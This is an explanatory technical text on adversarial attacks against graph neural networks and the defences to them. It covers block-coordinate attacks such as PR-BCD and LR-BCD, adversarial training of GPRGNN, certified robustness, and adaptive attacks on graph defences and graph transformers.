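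1. Choose b pairs at random. All other pairs have the value 0.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack loss for the pairs in the block, and move their values in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the values, so that each lies between 0 and 1 and their sum is no more than the budget Δ.
4. Keep the pairs with high values, replace the others with new random pairs, and go back to step 2.
5. After the last round, draw graphs with whole links and keep the most damaging one, as in the PGD attack.

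Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$P_t=\Pi_\Delta\big(P_{t-1}+\alpha_t\nabla_P L_{\text{atk}}(P_{t-1})\big),$$

where P holds the values, α is the step size and Π is the projection. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) describes step 4 as "survival-of-the-fittest". A damaging change that enters the block by chance tends to stay there, so the attack can collect such changes without ever holding all the pairs in memory. The extra memory it needs grows only with the size of the block, and *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023) notes that Geisler and colleagues ran it on graphs of up to 100 million nodes.

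The attack doesn't try every pair of nodes on a large graph. On the 170,000-node graph, Gosch and colleagues ran 400 rounds with blocks of 3 million pairs, which can cover at most about 8% of all pairs. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* reports that on small graphs PR-BCD does about as well as an attack on all pairs at once, and sometimes better. Block size matters more on large graphs, so robust accuracy measured there may be further above the true value.

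The loss also matters, because the attack has to spend one budget on many nodes. Cross-entropy would waste changes on nodes that the model already gets wrong, much as it wastes effort on wrong pixels in segmentation. Gosch and colleagues therefore use the tanh margin,

$$L_{\text{atk}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal A}\tanh\Big(\max_{c\neq y_i}z_{i,c}-z_{i,y_i}\Big),$$

where 𝒜 is the set of nodes under attack and z_{i,c} is node i's score for class c. The tanh function flattens out at both ends. A node that is wrong by a margin of 3 has only about 1% of the influence of a node on the decision boundary, and so does a node that is right by the same margin.

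### A limit at every node

Gosch and colleagues set the overall budget relative to the nodes under attack:

$$\Delta=\Big\lfloor \varepsilon\sum_{u\in\mathcal A}\frac{d_u}{2}\Big\rfloor,\qquad \Delta_u=\Big\lfloor \frac{d_u}{2}\Big\rfloor.$$

Here d_u is the number of links at node u, and the brackets mean rounding down. Two hundred test nodes with an average of four links have a total degree of 800, so with ε = 0.25 the attacker may make 0.25 × 800/2 = 100 changes. The limit Δ_u applies to each node separately.

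PR-BCD's projection enforces only the overall budget. Adding a separate limit for each node makes exact projection a hard optimisation problem, so LR-BCD, the locally constrained version, uses a greedy rule. It considers the proposed edge changes from highest value to lowest and accepts each one if the overall budget and the budgets of the two nodes the edge connects allow it.

Suppose the overall budget is two changes. Node A has three links and may have one change, B and C may have two each, D has one link and may have none, and E may have three. The table shows the result of applying each projection to five proposed changes.

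| Change | Value after the gradient step | PR-BCD | LR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1.2 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| A–C | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0 |
| D–E | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0 |
| B–C | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| C–E | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

PR-BCD subtracts 0.36 from every value so that they add up to 2. This leaves node A with 1.38 expected changes and node D with 0.34, both over their limits. LR-BCD clips the first value to 1 and accepts it, which uses up node A's budget. It then rejects A–C and D–E, and the last two changes use up the remaining overall budget. At the end of the attack, LR-BCD repeats the procedure, counting each change as 1. With these values, it would return A–B and B–C.

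A greedy rule can miss a better combination of edge changes. Gosch and colleagues tested for this by removing the limits at individual nodes, and LR-BCD then did about as much damage as PR-BCD on Cora-ML.

### Learnable diffusion

A GCN mixes each node's numbers with its neighbours' in fixed proportions, and training changes only the weights that process the features. GPRGNN learns the proportions as well:

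$$f(A,X)=\operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\tilde A^{\,k}H\Big).$$

An ordinary network first computes class scores H from each node's features alone. Multiplying H by the normalised adjacency matrix Ã mixes in the scores of direct neighbours, and multiplying k times brings in nodes up to k links away. The graph filter consists of the coefficients γ₀ to γ_K, with K = 10 here, which set how much each distance counts.

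If only γ₀ is non-zero, the model does not use the graph. If only γ₁ is non-zero, it mixes the scores as a GCN layer does. APPNP, another common model, uses many distances, but with fixed coefficients.

The four-node graph from the previous section shows why a flexible filter helps. The false link lowered node 1's GCN score from 1.32 to −0.33. The node's own feature is 1, so with γ₀ = γ₁ = 0.5 its score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.32 = 1.16 before the attack and 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.33 after it, and the node keeps its class. Adversarial training can find such coefficients in GPRGNN, whereas a GCN's filter has none to adjust. However, giving neighbours less weight also means they do less to correct a node's own features when those are misleading.

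ChebNetII, the other learnable model in the study, builds its filter from Chebyshev polynomials instead of simple powers. The first two are T₀ = I and T₁ = L, where L is an adjacency matrix normalised without links from nodes to themselves, and the rest follow from T_k = 2L T_{k−1} − T_{k−2}. Each T_k is a polynomial in L (T₂ is 2L² − I, for example), so the filter is still a weighted sum of powers. Fixed extra weights reduce the large swings that high-degree polynomials can make between the points they fit.

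### Results on unseen nodes

Gosch and colleagues trained the models with labels for 20 nodes per class and used another 20 per class for validation. They held back 10% of the nodes for testing and added them to the graph only after training. They also used the remaining nodes in training, but without labels.

The models first trained for ten epochs without an attack. Adversarial training then ran 20 attack steps with ε = 0.2 before each model update, and stopped when the loss on attacked validation nodes no longer improved. The adversarially trained models also used self-training, but the pseudo-labels cannot contain information about test nodes that are not yet in the graph.

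These results are for Citeseer at ε = 0.25, averaged over three random splits. The adversarially trained models used LR-BCD as the training attack.

| Model | Training | Clean | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| GCN | Self-training only | 73.1% | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| GCN | Self-training and adversarial | 71.8% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
| Soft Median | Ordinary | 72.9% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
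| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| GPRGNN | Self-training only | 73.7% | 63.7% | 57.6% |
| GPRGNN | Self-training and adversarial | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| ChebNetII | Ordinary | 73.1% | 55.7% | 45.6% |
| ChebNetII | Self-training and adversarial | 75.7% | 61.7% | 54.0% |

Soft Median, a defence from the same paper as PR-BCD, replaces the weighted average of neighbours with something closer to a median, so a few unusual neighbours have less influence.

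The adversarially trained GPRGNN loses 3.6 points under LR-BCD, while an ordinary GCN loses 26.7. Most of GPRGNN's 19.3-point gain over ordinary training comes from self-training (12.9 points), and adding the attack contributes the other 6.4. For the GCN, adding the attack brings just 1.7 points, which fits the argument that a fixed filter limits what training can achieve.

The comparison with Soft Median is also uneven, because that model had no self-training. Self-training alone is enough to put GPRGNN ahead of it.

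Citeseer's test set has only about 210 nodes, and the standard errors for GPRGNN are around four points, so a gain of 6.4 points on this dataset alone would be weak evidence. In a separate comparison on Citeseer, the adversarially trained GPRGNN scored 64.6% instead of 70.1%. It still beat its ordinary version, which scored 49.1%, and GRAND, a defence that trains on randomly altered features.

The other datasets make the case stronger. All but the last column below give accuracy under LR-BCD at ε = 0.25.

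| Dataset | GCN, ordinary | GPRGNN, ordinary | GPRGNN, self-training only | GPRGNN, adversarial | Clean accuracy of the last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.9% | 61.7% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 82.4% |
| Cora-ML | 48.5% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| Pubmed | 52.8% | 54.0% | 61.8% | 74.7% | 80.5% |
| WikiCS | 35.4% | 49.7% | not reported | 62.8% | 73.3% |
| Synthetic graph | 45.1% | 59.6% | not reported | 67.0% | 85.5% |
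| Squirrel | 15.8% | 28.4% | not reported | 33.8% | 37.8% |

Adding the attack to self-training improves results by 2.4 points on Cora, 8.9 on Cora-ML and 12.9 on Pubmed. Adversarial training therefore helps on unseen nodes. It also helps on Squirrel and the synthetic graph, where linked nodes usually belong to different classes.

Adversarial training hardly reduces clean accuracy. Compared with an ordinary GPRGNN, accuracy rises slightly on Cora, Pubmed and WikiCS, and falls most on Squirrel, by 2.2 points. Image classifiers with a fixed network and dataset usually lose more accuracy.

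### Certified accuracy

Gosch and colleagues also computed certificates, which give a lower bound on robustness, using Bojchevski and colleagues' sparse smoothing method. The method makes many random copies of the graph, deleting each link with probability 0.6 and adding each missing link with probability 0.01, and takes the model's most common prediction for each node. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, adding or deleting up to a stated number of links cannot change that prediction. The guarantee is statistical, with a significance level of 5% and 100,000 copies.

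The table gives the share of Citeseer nodes that are both correct and certified.

| Model | No change | 3 added links | 5 deleted links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 38.3% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| GCN, adversarial (LR-BCD) | 35.3% | 12.4% | 17.9% |
| Soft Median | 63.5% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 56.2% | 44.1% | 46.1% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial (LR-BCD) | 72.3% | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial (PR-BCD) | 71.2% | 70.7% | 70.7% |

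The adversarially trained GPRGNN is clearly the best of these models, but the test favours models that make little use of links. Citeseer has about 2,100 nodes with an average of 3.5 links each. In a random copy, a typical node keeps 1.4 of its real links and gains about 21 false ones. A model that ignored the links would score the same in all three columns. The two adversarially trained GPRGNN models come close to this, so their certificates partly reflect how little they depend on the links.

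The guarantee also applies only to the vote over many random copies of the graph, not to a single run of the model on the supplied graph.

### A citation network of 170,000 papers

The OGB-arXiv dataset is a citation network of about 170,000 papers. On this dataset, adversarial training with LR-BCD used less than 20 gigabytes of memory and took about ten seconds per epoch. Gosch and colleagues estimate that Xu and colleagues' version would need several terabytes of memory.

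Every training node in this dataset has a label, so the models used no self-training and the results show the effect of adversarial training alone. The models below were trained at ε = 0.05, and the LR-BCD attack could change up to a quarter of a node's links.

| Model | Training | Clean | LR-BCD, 1% | LR-BCD, 5% | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | Ordinary | 70.6% | 61.6% | 52.4% | 48.4% | 46.9% |
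| APPNP | LR-BCD | 68.2% | 63.1% | 56.5% | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 71.9% | 63.9% | 54.6% | 52.3% | 50.3% |
| GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 70.9% | 64.4% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 48.4% |

GPRGNN gains about a point or less under LR-BCD and loses 1.9 points under PR-BCD at the largest budget. APPNP, whose filter is fixed, gains up to 5.6 points and ends up slightly more robust than GPRGNN at 5% and 10%, though it loses 2.4 points of clean accuracy. The advantage that learnable diffusion has on small citation networks does not appear on this large graph. Gosch and colleagues suggest that the graph's different structure is the reason, since changing just 1% of its links lowers accuracy sharply.

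They describe the scaling result more favourably. After GPRGNN training at ε = 0.1, an attacker needed twice as many changes to push accuracy below that of a network that uses only the features. Both descriptions can be true because accuracy falls slowly at large budgets, where a small gain in accuracy can correspond to many more changes.

### When the training and test attacks differ

LR-BCD and PR-BCD allow different changes, so a defender has to choose which one to train against. These are GPRGNN's results with each choice, again at ε = 0.25.

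| Dataset | Trained on LR-BCD, tested on LR-BCD | Trained on LR-BCD, tested on PR-BCD | Trained on PR-BCD, tested on LR-BCD | Trained on PR-BCD, tested on PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 70.1% | 60.9% | 68.5% | 64.3% |
| Cora | 70.0% | 60.9% | 72.1% | 66.3% |
| Cora-ML | 74.4% | 60.8% | 76.7% | 69.0% |
| Pubmed | 74.7% | 59.9% | 76.3% | 68.8% |

On Citeseer, the model trained on LR-BCD resists that attack better than the model trained on PR-BCD does, and the reverse is true for PR-BCD attacks. Gosch and colleagues use this result to argue that defenders should choose the permitted changes to suit the application. On the other three datasets, the model trained on PR-BCD is more robust to both attacks.

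The learned coefficients suggest why. After training on PR-BCD, GPRGNN gives noticeable weight only to γ₀, γ₂ and, to a lesser extent, γ₄, while the odd coefficients are close to zero. The even terms mostly return a node's own information, because an even number of steps can lead to a neighbour and back. The model has learned to discount a node's direct neighbours, as it did on the karate club network. Training on LR-BCD preserves more of the ordinary filter, because the attacker can change at most half of a node's links and the rest remain informative.

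After training without limits at each node, the model still uses the links to some extent. Changing the links wouldn't affect the accuracy of a network that used only features, but PR-BCD lowers the accuracy of the Cora model trained on it from 79.9% to 66.3%. Even powers also bring in information from nodes two links away.

Clean accuracy differed most on Cora, where training on PR-BCD gave 79.9% and training on LR-BCD gave about 82.5%. On the other three datasets the difference was about a point or less. A developer who compared only robust accuracy would still choose PR-BCD on most of these datasets, and might end up with a model that gains little from using a graph. Reporting the accuracy of a feature-only network alongside the others would reveal this.

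### Attacks designed for graph defences

Most graph defences have not been tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 defences and found that researchers had almost always tested them with changes designed to fool a different model, usually a simplified GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues chose seven popular defences of different kinds before running any experiments, and designed adaptive attacks for each.

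The tests used Cora-ML and Citeseer with five random splits. They covered evasion and poisoning attacks, both on all test nodes together and on single nodes. The attacker could change up to 15% of the graph's links or, when targeting a single node, up to twice the number of links that node had. Mujkanovic and colleagues also retuned the defences to make them as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy, so that poor settings would not explain a failure.

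To compare defences across budgets, they plotted the accuracy c(b) left by the strongest attack at each budget b, and measured the area between this curve and the accuracy a_MLP of a feature-only network:

$$\mathrm{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\mathrm{MLP}}\big)\,db.$$

The integral stops at b₀, where the two accuracies are equal, because beyond that point the defender would do better to ignore the graph. For attacks on single nodes, the measure was the ordinary area under the curve.

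The adaptive attacks reduced these scores by 40% on average compared with the transferred attacks. Almost half of the defences were less robust than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust. GRAND and Soft Median kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than earlier papers reported.

Some defences were easy to break. Jaccard-GCN, for example, removes edges between nodes whose features have little in common. An attacker who knows this can consider only edges that the filter would keep, and the first working attack took half an hour.

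SVD-GCN took about three days. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the main patterns in the links and discards the rest. An attack made against an ordinary GCN wastes changes on links that the approximation discards, and gradients through the approximation are unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore approximated its effect on a change δA:

$$\mathrm{LR}(A+\delta A)\approx \mathrm{LR}(A)+\delta A\circ W.$$

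LR stands for the low-rank approximation, and each entry of W estimates how much of a change to that link would remain after the approximation. This gives the attacker a usable gradient. Targeting links to nodes that already had many links was especially effective, and accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% with 2% of the links changed. The attack used the approximation only to find the changes, and the final test used the complete defence.

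The most damaging changes differ between defences. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GRAND, Soft Median and GNNGuard, which reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tried the attack designed for each model on the other models, the model's own attack did the most damage in 15 of 16 cases.

They released their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of these graphs is not robust, and nobody needs to design a new attack to show it. Passing is much weaker evidence, since SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had not included the graphs made against it. Claims based only on a fixed set of altered graphs therefore apply only to those graphs, and a defender should not expect them to hold against an attacker who has studied the model.

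Mujkanovic and colleagues left out adversarial training, so the 40% figure does not apply to it. An adaptive poisoning attack would have to compute gradients through a training run that itself contains many attacks, which takes a great deal of computation. Adversarial training under poisoning would also protect the neighbourhood of an already corrupted graph, which might reinforce the attacker's changes. They added that the gains reported by then came from other techniques such as self-training, a problem that Gosch and colleagues later examined.

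### How strong the tests of adversarial training were

Gosch and colleagues met the main requirement for an evaluation by running PR-BCD and LR-BCD afresh against each trained model. GPRGNN is also fully differentiable, so it has no obvious component that would mask the gradient.

However, PR-BCD does not always seem to find the worst change. At the same ε, PR-BCD's looser limits allow every graph that LR-BCD can produce, so a perfect PR-BCD attack would lower accuracy at least as much. On Citeseer at ε = 0.25, an ordinary graph attention network (GAT), which sets the weight of each link from the two nodes' features, kept 35.7% accuracy under PR-BCD but only 29.4% under LR-BCD. The worst-case accuracy under PR-BCD's limits is therefore at most 29.4%.

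The same thing happened to the ordinary GPRGNN on OGB-arXiv with 1% of links changed, where accuracy was 64.8% under PR-BCD and 63.9% under LR-BCD. It did not happen to GPRGNN on the four small citation networks, but reporting the lower of the two accuracies for each graph would be safer.

Tests with other attacks were limited. On Citeseer at ε = 0.25, an adversarially trained GPRGNN kept 64.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 57.6% for an ordinary one. It kept 73.1% under DICE, which deletes links within classes and adds links between them, but DICE is too weak to be an informative test, since an ordinary GCN kept 68.8%. PGD, PR-BCD and LR-BCD all use gradients computed through fractional links, so a brute-force search, which needs no gradient, would be a useful check. Mujkanovic and colleagues used one on single nodes, trying each nearby link in turn and keeping the most damaging change,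 and it was usually their most effective attack in that setting.

### Graph transformers and injected nodes

Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, extended this work to graph transformers, in which every node can use information from every other node, linked or not. These models learn about the graph's structure partly from positional encodings, which are numbers that describe a node's position in the graph. Some encodings depend on whole numbers, such as how many links a node has or its distance from another node, and these have no meaning when an attack adds three-tenths of a link.

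Foth and colleagues replaced such components with continuous versions that give the same output on any real graph. Graphormer, for instance, stores a separate list of numbers for each link count a node can have. If an attack gives a node 3.3 links, the continuous version adds 70% of each number in the list for three links to 30% of the matching number in the list for four.

To compute distances, the attack treats a link with value a as having length 1/a, so that a link with a tiny value does not create a shortcut. A full link has length 1, while a link with value 0.1 has length 10 and changes the shortest path only if the existing route is longer than 10.

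In attacks on five graph transformers, some were even more fragile than older graph networks. The attacks included node injection, in which the attacker adds new nodes instead of only changing links between existing ones. This is often more realistic, since opening a new account on a social network is easier than controlling someone else's. On two fake-news datasets, changing 2% of the links through injected nodes could halve a model's accuracy.

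Those injection tests used classifiers of whole graphs, so they don't show how robust a node classifier would be to injected nodes, such as fake papers in a citation network. Foth and colleagues did attack node classifiers by changing links, in the inductive setting. They also report that adversarial training with the new attacks made graph transformers substantially more robust, and that these flexible models can benefit more from it than older graph networks. This agrees with the GPRGNN results on small graphs, but the OGB-arXiv results give reason to doubt that flexibility always helps.
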